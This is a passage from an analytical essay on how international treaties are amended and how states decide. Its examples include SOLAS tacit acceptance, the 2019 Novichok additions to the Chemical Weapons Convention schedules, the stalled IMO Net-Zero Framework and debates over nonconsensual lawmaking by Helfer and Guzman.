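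Article VIII of the 1974 convention, which i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* reproduces, sets out the steps for most of the technical annex:

1. The IMO's Secretary-General circulates a government's proposal at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. All parties may take part in the committee, even if they don't belong to the IMO. Two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment, as long as a third of all parties are present.
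3. The Secretary-General sends the adopted text to all parties, who have two years to object. When it adopts the text, the committee can choose a different period by another two-thirds vote, but no less than one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the deadline, for every party that has not objected.

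The tonnage condition protects the states with the most ships. A few governments could meet it, because so much of the world's fleet is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands.

An amendment would enter into force 30 months after the Secretary-General sent it out if the committee kept the default two-year objection period. The IMO says amendments generally take 18 to 24 months, so the committee must usually choose a shorter period. The shortest possible time from proposal to binding rule is about two years, compared with 14 months for a Montreal adjustment.

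Some IMO amendments still need explicit acceptance, and these can take years to enter into force. An amendment to the IMO's founding convention, adopted in 1993, took nine years, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*. Amendments adopted in 1971 to the convention on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may be loaded, are still not in force more than half a century later, according to i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966*. By contrast, governments had used tacit acceptance to amend the 1974 SOLAS convention 58 times by 2021, and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times, according to *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023).

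A government can maintain an objection to a SOLAS amendment indefinitely, as Norway does with whaling, but its shipowners may face problems in foreign ports. Ports normally accept certificates from a ship's own government as proof that the ship meets the rules. Once an amendment is in force, the states that accepted it no longer have to recognise an objecting state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. Port officials who doubt that a ship is safe can stop it from sailing.

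A government that only needs more time is better off exempting itself from the amendment than refusing it. The exemption can last up to a year, or longer if the committee has allowed it, and other states must still recognise the government's certificates. Changes to the structure of ships also normally apply only to new ships. SOLAS therefore makes it much easier to delay an amendment than to refuse it, which probably explains why an opt-out does so much less damage here than in whaling. A cargo ship needs other countries to let it into port, whereas Norwegian whalers can hunt near their own coast and sell at home.

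Amendments to the SOLAS articles and to the first chapter of the annex still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the parties that accept them. Other IMO treaties also use tacit acceptance, including MARPOL, the pollution convention at issue in the 2025 vote on shipping emissions. Outside shipping, silence also counts as acceptance under the International Health Regulations.

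### Technical changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with the strictest rules for Schedule 1. Adding a chemical to a schedule changes what governments must declare and what inspectors can check. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

The convention has a faster procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to its annexes. Article XV applies this procedure to every change in the lists of chemicals, so nobody can argue that a new entry is too political for it. The procedure does not cover some sensitive provisions, such as those on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another at short notice.

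Any party can propose a change. The Director-General of the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the OPCW's Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If no party objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands, whether for adoption or rejection. If any party objects, the decision goes to the Conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

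A state that objects can therefore force a debate and a decision by all the parties, but it cannot exempt itself as it could under SOLAS.

The parties first used the procedure to change the lists after an attack with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. The lists had not changed since the convention entered into force in 1997. Most of the dates below come from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), and the last two come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

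| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | A Novichok agent poisons a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England |
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose additions to Schedule 1 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own package of five proposals |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociates itself |
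| 25 February 2019 | The Council votes to reject Russia's package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation, and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies all parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes bind all parties |

The procedure took 600 days from proposal to binding rule. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have been approved in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect that October, so the objections delayed it by about eight months. Almost as much time had passed before the procedure began. Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the lists in April 2018, and later that month Russia suggested that the Director-General draft changes. But the convention leaves proposals to the parties, and Kelle writes that those asking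 for a draft did not fully appreciate this. There was also little verified information about Novichok agents, and the OPCW's scientific advisers had to review what was known.

The procedure produced an agreement even though Britain had accused Russia of being behind the attack, which Russia denied. The Council had rejected Russia's package largely because the OPCW's staff judged that one of the five proposals did not qualify for Schedule 1. Russia revised the package, and the Conference adopted both sets of changes together. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* notes that Russia shifted its position after the others accepted its alternative. Russia could not have vetoed the joint proposal on its own, but by objecting it gained seven months to bargain.

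The updated lists soon proved to have a gap. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. Kelle takes this as evidence of the limits of lists, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general ban. Adding an entry takes about a year, so the lists will probably always lag behind chemists who can alter a molecule.

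The convention's ordinary amendments follow a stricter rule. A majority of all parties must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify. The amendment then binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent. If 100 of the 193 parties voted yes and the rest abstained, 100 ratifications would bind all 193. A state that doesn't want an amendment therefore has to attend and vote against it, which blocks the amendment for everyone.

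### Amendments that bind states that voted against them

Certain amendments to the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, bind even members that reject them, according to Helfer (2007) in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*. Three fifths of the members must accept such an amendment, and together they must hold 85 per cent of the votes. Each member's share of the votes depends largely on the size of its economy.

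Any member or group with more than 15 per cent of the votes can therefore block an amendment. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it alone has a veto. Smaller members have some protection too, because every member must accept an amendment that would remove a member's right to withdraw or to refuse a change in its own quota, the contribution on which its votes largely depend.

This procedure can be slow even though it binds members that don't accept an amendment, because members still have to accept it one by one until they reach both thresholds. The IMF's governors approved a reform of its executive board in December 2010, but it only entered into force in January 2016, after the US Congress had agreed.

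Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment similarly binds every member once two thirds of the General Assembly's members adopt it and two thirds of the UN's members ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 seats to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against the amendment, and either could have blocked it by not ratifying, but both ratified and it took effect in August 1965. A member that loses such a vote has less freedom than it would in the IMF, which members can leave at any time, because the Charter has no withdrawal clause. Security Council resolutions can also bind all members, but they don't change the Charter.

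Other treaties protect their most important members in the same way. An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty can bind a state that never accepted it, as Bélanger and Morin point out, but only if the three countries that negotiated the treaty consent. The International Tropical Timber Agreement gives exporting and importing countries 1,000 votes each and requires a majority in both groups, much as Montreal adjustments do. Once enough of its members have accepted an amendment, the rest have 90 days to accept it or cease to be parties.

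### How common are these procedures?

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental agreements between three or more states, signed between 1857 and 2015. Only 335, just under half, include specific rules for amendment. Some of these have separate procedures for different parts, such as the main text and the annexes, so the sample contains 491 procedures. Bélanger and Morin coded each by how states adopt an amendment, when it enters into force and whom it binds. They found 52 combinations of rules, which they reduced to four types.

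| Type | What a dissenting state can do | Procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Block the amendment for everyone | 166 (34%) | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Block its adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 100 (20%) | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | Stay out, but not block it | 193 (39%) | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | Accept it or leave the treaty | 30 (6%) | 1.40 |

Two procedures were too unclear to classify or fell outside the types. More than half of the rest give every party a veto, so an amendment clause does not necessarily make a treaty easy to change. However, the vetoes are mostly in treaties with few parties. The median treaty with a hard veto has 8 parties, compared with 38 for those with a soft majority. The mix of types has hardly changed over time, even though governments now include an amendment clause in most new environmental agreements.

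Treaties with a soft majority procedure have changed the most often. That doesn't prove that the procedure is the cause, because governments use it especially for technical annexes, which need updating more often than the main text. Governments have amended treaties with no amendment clause 0.10 times on average. That doesn't prove that the missing clause is the cause either, because many of these are small agreements that may not have needed changes.

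Very few procedures can bind a state that neither accepts an amendment nor leaves the treaty. Of the 30 procedures in the hard majority type, only 16 can do this. The other 14 end the membership of a party that doesn't accept the amendment. Even the 16 usually cover minor matters or have safeguards for the states with most at stake. For example, amendments to the International Plant Protection Convention bind all parties only if they create no new duties. A few procedures could impose serious duties on all parties, such as the one in a convention on the marine environment of West and Central Africa, but Bélanger and Morin found that nobody had ever used them.

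Powerful states seem to be part of the reason. Hard vetoes are more common where one party's economy is much larger than the others', and in treaties that include the United States or Russia. A government that can get its way by bargaining has little to gain from a procedure in which others could outvote it. The United States accepted majority amendment in the IMF, for example, but it had enough votes there to block any change.

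The soft majority, the most popular type, has a drawback: it can leave different groups of states with different duties under the same treaty. The Stockholm Convention on toxic, long-lasting chemicals began in 2001 with 12 substances, and its parties had added 20 more by the time of the survey. China had accepted 11 of the additions, India 8 and Australia none.

Bélanger and Morin suggest measuring the split by counting pairs of states. A treaty between six states contains 15 pairs, each of which owes the other its duties. If one state stays out of an amendment, its 5 pairs remain under the old text, a third of the total. If two stay out, 9 of the 15 do. More generally, if *k* of *n* parties stay out, the share of pairs under the old text is

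1 − (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

In a treaty with 100 parties, 10 dissenters would leave about 19 per cent of the pairs of states under the old text. This percentage is a good measure for duties that states owe mainly to one another, such as recognising each other's ship certificates, but it works less well when a few countries cause most of the harm. In a whaling treaty with 80 parties, a single objection by Norway would affect only 2.5 per cent of the pairs, but it would exempt one of the three countries that still hunt whales commercially.

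## Why do states that may vote almost always decide by consensus?

Since the Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989, its parties have been able to outvote one another on adjustments, but they appear never to have done so. Most bodies with similar powers behave the same way. An unused voting rule can still affect what governments agree to, because a government that refuses to compromise risks losing a vote. The rule has this effect only if the others might hold the vote and the loser would have to accept the result.

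### Where governments vote and where they don't

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best-known example. Under Article IX of its founding agreement, signed in 1994, members are to keep deciding by consensus, as they did under GATT, the older trade agreement. If they can't reach consensus, they are supposed to vote. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority is usually enough. Members did vote on a few matters in 1995, including Ecuador's accession. That November they agreed to seek consensus on accessions too, and they have hardly voted since.

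WTO members kept to consensus even when it stopped the organization's appeals body from working. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. The WTO's rules on disputes require consensus for appointments. Some trade lawyers argued that the General Council could fill the seats by majority vote, but the members never tried it.

The IMF's executive board can decide most questions by a majority of weighted votes, but its chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise added Novichok agents to its lists by consensus in 2019, although two thirds of the votes would have been enough.

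Voting is normal in some bodies, however. The parties to CITES, the wildlife trade convention, regularly vote on which species to protect. At their 2022 meeting in Panama, a committee voted 88 to 29 to restrict trade in requiem sharks. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes on which drugs belong on the international control lists. In December 2020 it voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest list.

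Losing these votes has fairly minor consequences. A country that loses in CITES can enter a reservation. The countries that lost the cannabis vote could keep their own bans, because the 1961 drug convention lets states be stricter than it requires. The commission also votes to put new drugs under control, which does create duties for the countries that lose, but its members are rarely much divided on those votes.

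### Why governments avoid votes

One explanation is that an outvoted government may not comply, or may leave, as Iceland and Japan left the whaling convention. If so, votes should be common where outvoted states can stay out without doing much harm, and rare where the majority needs their cooperation. CITES fits the first case well, and the WTO fits the second, because a trade rule has little effect if the largest importers ignore it.

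Another explanation is that the same governments will meet again on other matters. If so, votes should be rarer in bodies with a wide agenda, where a loser has many chances to retaliate. For an example of retaliation, though not after a vote, consider the climate talks. At Doha in 2012 the chair declared a package of decisions adopted despite objections from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. The following June the three countries held up one of the talks' standing bodies for its entire two-week session, demanding a discussion of how the talks make decisions.

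Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) gives a less flattering explanation. Steinberg argues that the United States and Europe could accept formal equality in the trade system because consensus still let them use their economic power. Developing countries would have outnumbered them in a majority vote. Consensus allowed the big economies to draft the main texts among themselves, learn from the discussion what weaker countries would tolerate, and then press those countries not to object.

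His main evidence is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new organisation, whose members had to accept nearly the whole package, including rules on intellectual property that many developing countries had resisted. Every government was formally free to refuse, but one that did would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets, which few could do without.

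Steinberg's account predicts that powerful states will resist voting where each country has one vote and accept it where votes reflect economic weight. They accepted weighted votes in the IMF, but it's less clear why the IMF's board so rarely counts them. Consensus also sometimes stops a large coalition that includes powerful members. In 2024 India and South Africa kept an agreement on investment out of the WTO's rules, though more than 120 members, including China and the European Union, supported it.

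The remaining explanation is that governments don't need to vote because they can work out beforehand how a vote would go. A government that expects to lose settles for whatever it can get. This would account for the IMF's board, and it fits the Novichok case, in which Russia had no veto and settled for a compromise. If this explanation is right, votes should be rare, and holdouts should get worse outcomes than they would if each had a veto. The claim about outcomes is hard to test, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have agreed under a different rule.

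### How a two-thirds fallback changes a compromise

In an invented example, nine states negotiate how much each must cut its emissions of a pollutant. If they fail to agree, no state cuts. Each state has a preferred cut and will accept up to twice that, because anything larger would be further from its preference than no cut at all. The most ambitious states write the proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it.

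| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred cut (%) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Largest acceptable cut (%) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If all nine must agree, the cut can't exceed 20 per cent, because A would reject anything higher. If six of the nine can decide for everyone, it can go as high as 60 per cent, the most that D will accept. When A, B and C are sure that the others would hold a vote, an offer of 55 per cent is better for them than holding out, so they accept it without a vote.

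Usually they can't be sure. Suppose they put the chance of a vote at *p* and expect the talks to settle at 20 per cent otherwise. If each extra point of cuts hurts them equally, they should accept any cut up to

20 + 40*p* per cent.

At *p* = 1/4 that is 30 per cent, and at *p* = 0 the voting rule makes no difference.

The rule also has no effect if the losers can opt out, since A, B and C would let the others outvote them and then stay outside. A vote might still achieve more than consensus. If all nine states pollute equally, six of them cutting 60 per cent would reduce the total by 40 per cent, twice as much as the consensus. But if A, B and C cause 70 per cent of the pollution, the vote would reduce the total by only 18 per cent, slightly less than the consensus.

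Finally, an outsider can change the result by pressuring one state. If a large country threatens D with tariffs until D will accept a cut of no more than 40 per cent, the largest cut that can win six votes drops from 60 to 40 per cent, even though no other state has changed its position.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework was a recent test of this. It would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships up to $380 a tonne for exceeding the limits. Governments planned to add it to the pollution convention MARPOL by tacit acceptance.

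IMO members can decide by vote but have traditionally sought consensus, according to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025). Before the decisive meeting in April 2025, more than 60 countries supported a simpler and stricter levy on every tonne of emissions. One analysis cited in the article found that they probably had enough votes to win. They gave up the levy and negotiated a credit-trading scheme closer to what China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia wanted, hoping for broader agreement.

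Even with the concession, states did not reach consensus. Saudi Arabia asked for a roll-call vote on whether to approve the draft, and lost. Saudi Arabia and the states that sided with it objected to circulating the text and reserved their position for the next meeting. The concession did win some support, since China and Brazil voted in favour. But it also lost some, because Pacific island countries that had wanted the levy abstained.

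| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | Approve the draft framework | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| 17 October 2025 | Adjourn for a year without deciding on adoption | 57 | 49 | 21 |
| 4 December 2026 | Adopt the framework | No vote | No vote | No vote |

The April figures come from IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025). Approval needed a simple majority of those voting, 40 of 79. Adoption in October needed two thirds, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework*. If governments had voted as they did in April, the framework would have passed with 80 per cent in favour.

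But the United States had left the April talks partway through and spent the following months campaigning against the framework. In September the State Department said it was preparing possible tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies, according to Bloomberg's *US Weighs Tariffs If Global Ship Emissions Charges Are Approved* (2025). On 10 October, days before the meeting, three US cabinet secretaries promised to fight the framework by "imposing costs on countries" that supported it, as AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reports.

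At the October meeting, some opposing states also attacked the procedure, proposing that the framework take effect only by explicit acceptance, although the IMO had amended its main conventions by tacit acceptance for 50 years. The shipowners' association BIMCO explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the text contained fixed dates that assumed the 16 months of the tacit procedure. Explicit acceptance could have taken much longer or never have been completed, and some duties might have applied to dates already past.

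Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that on the last morning the committee was due to vote first on the acceptance procedure and then on adoption. Instead, it voted on a one-year delay, which Singapore had suggested and Saudi Arabia had called a vote on, according to Schuler (2025), *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The motion needed only a simple majority, and it would have failed if four of the 57 governments in favour had voted against it.

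The framework's supporters might have lost the vote on adoption too. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief* describes the outcome as uncertain, with the opposition close to the one third it needed to block adoption. If the 106 governments that voted on the delay had all voted on adoption, a two-thirds majority would have required 71 votes, 22 more than the 49 cast against the delay. Some of those 22 might have come from governments that voted for the delay, since they did not necessarily oppose the framework. China, for example, voted for the delay after voting for the framework in April. A postponement probably also appealed to governments that didn't want to provoke Washington or publicly reverse their own April vote.

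The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but it's hard to say how much. BIMCO considers the support in April weaker than it looked, because many states with strong views had abstained. Governments may also have been more cautious in October because adoption, unlike approval of a draft, would have started the process of making the rule binding.

The extra year did not restore a safe majority. At the committee's meeting in spring 2026, 55 countries supported the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework* by the shipmasters' federation IFSMA. A handful of countries may have led the opposition, but by then they had well over a blocking third behind them. It is therefore hard to accept the view in the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that a handful of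 countries thwarted progress. Before the meeting, the State Department had drafted a cable arguing that members should end consideration of the framework, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*.

The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for resuming the adjourned session. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on 30 November the IMO gave that day to the regular committee instead, ruling out a vote. By then several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not include mandatory payments. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the two weeks of talks produced a three-page outline. It also cites a Financial Times report that a US official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework.

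The outline is weaker than the 2025 text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it replaces the two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would later split into two, without giving the new numbers. It also includes an option, based on an idea from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and others, that would let shipping companies invest in clean projects and earn a return instead of paying into a common fund. Compliance would start in 2030 at the earliest, and even this weaker version might not win a majority.

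The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said he had not wanted a vote because governments still had to write guidelines and set up verification and certification, and forcing a decision could make that work harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is the argument about needing the losers' cooperation, and it has some force here because enough objections could still have stopped the amendment after its adoption. The Maritime Executive reports that states with large fleets on their registers, whose objections carry the most weight, had joined the opposition.

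The committee is willing to vote on other matters. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-fourth session* (2026) records a roll-call vote at the same spring meeting on a resolution condemning Iran's actions around the Strait of Hormuz. That resolution did not amend a treaty, and it needed no action from the states that opposed it.

The possibility of a vote therefore seems to have worked much as it does in the invented example. In April 2025 the supporters could credibly threaten a vote, and they got a text with a price on emissions despite Saudi objections. Once they could no longer count on a two-thirds majority, the text moved towards their opponents' position. Courtesy also hurt the supporters, who gave up the levy for a consensus they did not get. After the adjournment, the compromise became the starting point for further concessions.

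### Talks that never settled whether to vote

Vanuatu's climate minister told journalists at the April 2025 meeting that a shipping measure would have "much more teeth" than anything he could get from the UN climate talks, according to Gabbatiss. One reason is that the parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule. Their draft rules of procedure contain one, Rule 42, but at their first meeting, in Berlin in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters wanted important decisions to require consensus. The parties have applied the draft rules without Rule 42 ever since. As a last resort, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the convention, but it binds only the parties that accept it.

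Without a vote, much depends on the chair. At Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final package, and the Mexican chair declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. A chair can overrule an isolated government this way but would probably not try it against the United States or China, so the practice gives powerful states a firmer veto than weak states have, much as Steinberg would predict.

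The draft rules of procedure for the plastics treaty talks, which began in 2022, allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance if consensus failed. But governments were applying the draft only provisionally, and at the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others disputed the voting rule. The argument took up about two of the five days and ended with a statement recording that governments disagreed. Later sessions in Busan in December 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

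The lack of a vote only partly explains this. About 100 of the roughly 170 governments taking part in Busan supported limits on plastic production, so they might have fallen short of two thirds in a vote. But because there was no vote, opponents could refuse any production limits without worrying that the others would adopt them anyway.

### When is an unused vote worth having?

Threatening to call a vote is useful only if supporters have votes to spare. At the IMO, a margin that looked comfortable in April had disappeared by October, and a powerful opponent could see which governments to press. A two-thirds threshold makes blocking easier, because the opponent needs only slightly more than a third of the votes. Supporters also need to control the timetable, because a simple majority can adjourn the meeting before the adoption vote is held.

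The supporters must also be able to do without the states they outvote, or have some way of keeping them in. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, none of them from those three countries, and entered into force the next year. India blocked consensus on the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the General Assembly adopted that too, by 158 votes to 3. But that treaty can't enter into force without India's ratification, so the vote produced a finished text but didn't make the ban binding.

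By these standards, the WTO's power to vote puts little pressure on governments to settle, because members have not used it for three decades, even with the appeals body at stake. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule is also unused, but it probably puts more pressure on a lone holdout, which can't escape an adjustment without leaving the treaty and facing trade bans. A bloc of industrialised countries large enough to block a proposal has much less reason to settle.

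## Is state consent losing its place in international law?

If the parties to the Montreal Protocol ever outvoted a member state, that state would have a legal duty its government had opposed. Some lawyers would say the government agreed to this when it joined, while others call such agreement a fiction. There is a separate disagreement over whether states obey rules they didn't accept.

### Helfer's trade-off between joining and complying

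Helfer calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that belongs to a treaty or organisation but has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted the rule. His definition covers UN Security Council resolutions, amendments that bind all members once a majority adopts them, and rulings in which international courts interpret a treaty well beyond what its parties originally agreed. It also covers tacit acceptance, even though a government can usually still opt out. It does not cover treaties ratified under pressure. For example, the European Union required East European countries to ratify certain treaties before they could become members, but those ratifications counted as consent as long as each country followed its own procedures.

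Because ratification is voluntary, some of the states affected by a problem will stay out of the treaty meant to solve it. Helfer calls this the participation deficit. One advantage of requiring consent is that governments mostly join treaties they expect to keep. Governments therefore tend to produce either modest treaties with many parties or demanding ones with few.

Binding states without their consent closes the participation deficit but may lead more of them to break the rules. An unwilling state could in theory renegotiate, use an escape clause or leave, but Helfer thinks these options are usually so slow or burdensome that breaking the rule is more attractive. For example, countries of the former Soviet Union could not cut ozone-depleting chemicals on schedule in the early 1990s. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Helfer cites, points out that leaving the Montreal Protocol would have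 made them worse off and that the other parties refused to renegotiate.

Whether the gain in participation outweighs the loss in compliance depends on what Helfer calls the problem structure, mainly how many states are involved and what each gains by cooperating or cheating. In an invented example, ten countries decide whether to freeze terrorist funds. Each country loses 2 units by freezing them and gains 5 if all ten do so, but no country gains anything if one refuses, because the money moves there. The same countries also decide whether to cut a pollutant. A country that makes the cut loses 2 units, and each of the ten countries gains 0.5 from it.

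| Net result per country | All ten act | One refuses: result for that country | One refuses: result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing funds | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Cutting pollution | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

In game theory terms, freezing funds is a Stag Hunt. A country that expects the rest to comply has no reason to cheat, even if it never agreed to the rule. Pollution is a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which a country gains 1.5 units by cheating whatever the others do. Binding it therefore achieves little unless the penalty for cheating is worth more than 1.5 units. The Montreal Protocol has such penalties. Helfer notes that when Mauritania failed to comply, the other parties withdrew its developing-country status and the important benefits that came with it.

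However, the Stag Hunt result requires a lot of trust. In the example, freezing funds is worthwhile for a country only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that *all* nine others will do the same. If each of them complies independently with the same probability, that probability has to be above 90 per cent. With 192 others, as in the UN, it has to be above 99.5 per cent, which is more assurance than any legal text can provide.

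Helfer acknowledges that terrorist attacks continued after the Security Council acted, and suggests that a "Weaker Link" game may be more realistic. In this game, the least secure country creates the greatest risk, but extra effort in other countries still helps a little. This gives rich countries a reason to pay for better security in poor ones, though countries that feel safe may still do too little.

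Helfer expects nonconsensual rules to work worst in human rights, because a government can usually respect or violate its own citizens' rights regardless of what other governments do. In the late 1990s, for instance, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights treaties or the jurisdiction of tribunals after rulings that effectively abolished the death penalty there.

His evidence on the environment is thinner. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how well an outvoted party would comply. Helfer wrote that such procedures had yet to be tested among deeply divided states. That is still largely true, as the IMO's members have avoided a final vote on their shipping framework.

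### Guzman's case against consent

Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that international lawyers value consent too highly. If every affected state must agree, only changes that leave all of them better off can pass. Suppose a reform would give nine states 10 units each and leave a tenth 5 units worse off. The net gain is 85 units, but if the others need the tenth state's participation, it can block the reform by staying out. The others could compensate it for its loss, and governments often do bargain this way. But the tenth state may demand far more than 5 units, and Guzman doesn't think concessions solve the problem.

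Guzman is also less worried than Helfer about broken rules. He points out that everyone would comply with a rule requiring people to breathe, but it wouldn't be worth having. The ban on war crimes is worth having if it prevents some of them, even though most wars involve them. He adds that consent doesn't guarantee compliance. Many developing countries accepted the WTO's intellectual property rules only because membership required it, and compliance with those rules has been a major issue.

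These examples are good evidence that a widely broken rule can be useful. They are weaker evidence that a rule imposed on states would be useful, because nearly all states have accepted the main treaties on war crimes. A government that never accepted a rule has an extra excuse for ignoring it, and governments may start using that excuse for other rules from the same body.

Guzman's remedy is milder than his title suggests. He wants states to give more weight to soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding, from international organisations and tribunals. This would not require every state to agree, and a state that objects to a standard could still decline to follow it without breaking the law.

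### When the Security Council legislated

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It requires all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. Earlier binding resolutions had dealt with particular conflicts, but this one set general rules with no end date. It binds members because they agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions.

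The Council could act so quickly partly because, as after Chernobyl, much of the text already existed. According to Helfer, the core duties came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified. The Council also avoided a hard question by leaving out a general definition of terrorism, on which UN members had never agreed. Each government could therefore decide whom the resolution covered.

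A new body, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, asked every state to report on what it had done. All 191 UN members had sent at least one report by 2003. Although the resolution had not provided for it, the committee also began arranging technical help for governments that lacked the means to comply. Helfer takes this as a sign that the Weaker Link game fits the problem.

By early 2005 states had reportedly frozen $147 million belonging to people and groups linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, though Helfer notes that the figure may be inflated. The 1999 convention had 156 parties by April 2007. The resolution had urged states to join it, but many would probably have done so because of the attacks alone, and signatures surged in the three months after them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the legal duty.

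Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must not help such groups get these weapons, and must pass laws and control the relevant materials. The main weapons treaties dealt mostly with states' own actions, and the exposure in early 2004 of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had made this gap look urgent.

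This time governments argued about the method. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, questioned whether 15 states should legislate for all the others, though it voted in favour. India, which was not on the Council and had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, warned that it would not accept an interpretation that imposed duties from treaties it had not joined. The final text states that nothing in it changes states' rights and duties under the main weapons treaties. China opposed a reference to intercepting shipments, and the sponsors dropped it.

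Resolution 1540 was adopted seven months after President Bush proposed such a resolution in September 2003, so it took longer than the Chernobyl conventions. But those conventions bound only a handful of states at first, whereas the resolution bound all 191 UN members on the day it was adopted. When the subject is contested, the Council's main advantage may therefore be the number of states it can bind rather than its speed.

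More than 180 states have since reported on how they carry out Resolution 1540. But a report doesn't prove that a laboratory or border post is secure, and reviews have kept finding gaps in national laws. The committee that oversees the work began with a mandate of at most two years, which the Council has extended to 2032.

The Council has created few other general duties, mostly on terrorism. In 2014 it required states to criminalise travel abroad to join terrorist groups, and in 2017 it required them to collect data on air passengers. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The five could agree on terrorism because the duties were aimed at non-state groups that all of them wanted to stop. On most other subjects, a permanent member would have to accept limits on its own conduct. In 2021 Russia vetoed a much weaker resolution that would have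 made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. In 2024 it vetoed one that reaffirmed an existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The objections of 2004 also make general duties harder to propose, because many governments see such duties as a way for the permanent members to write rules for everyone else.

### Are informal rules replacing treaties?

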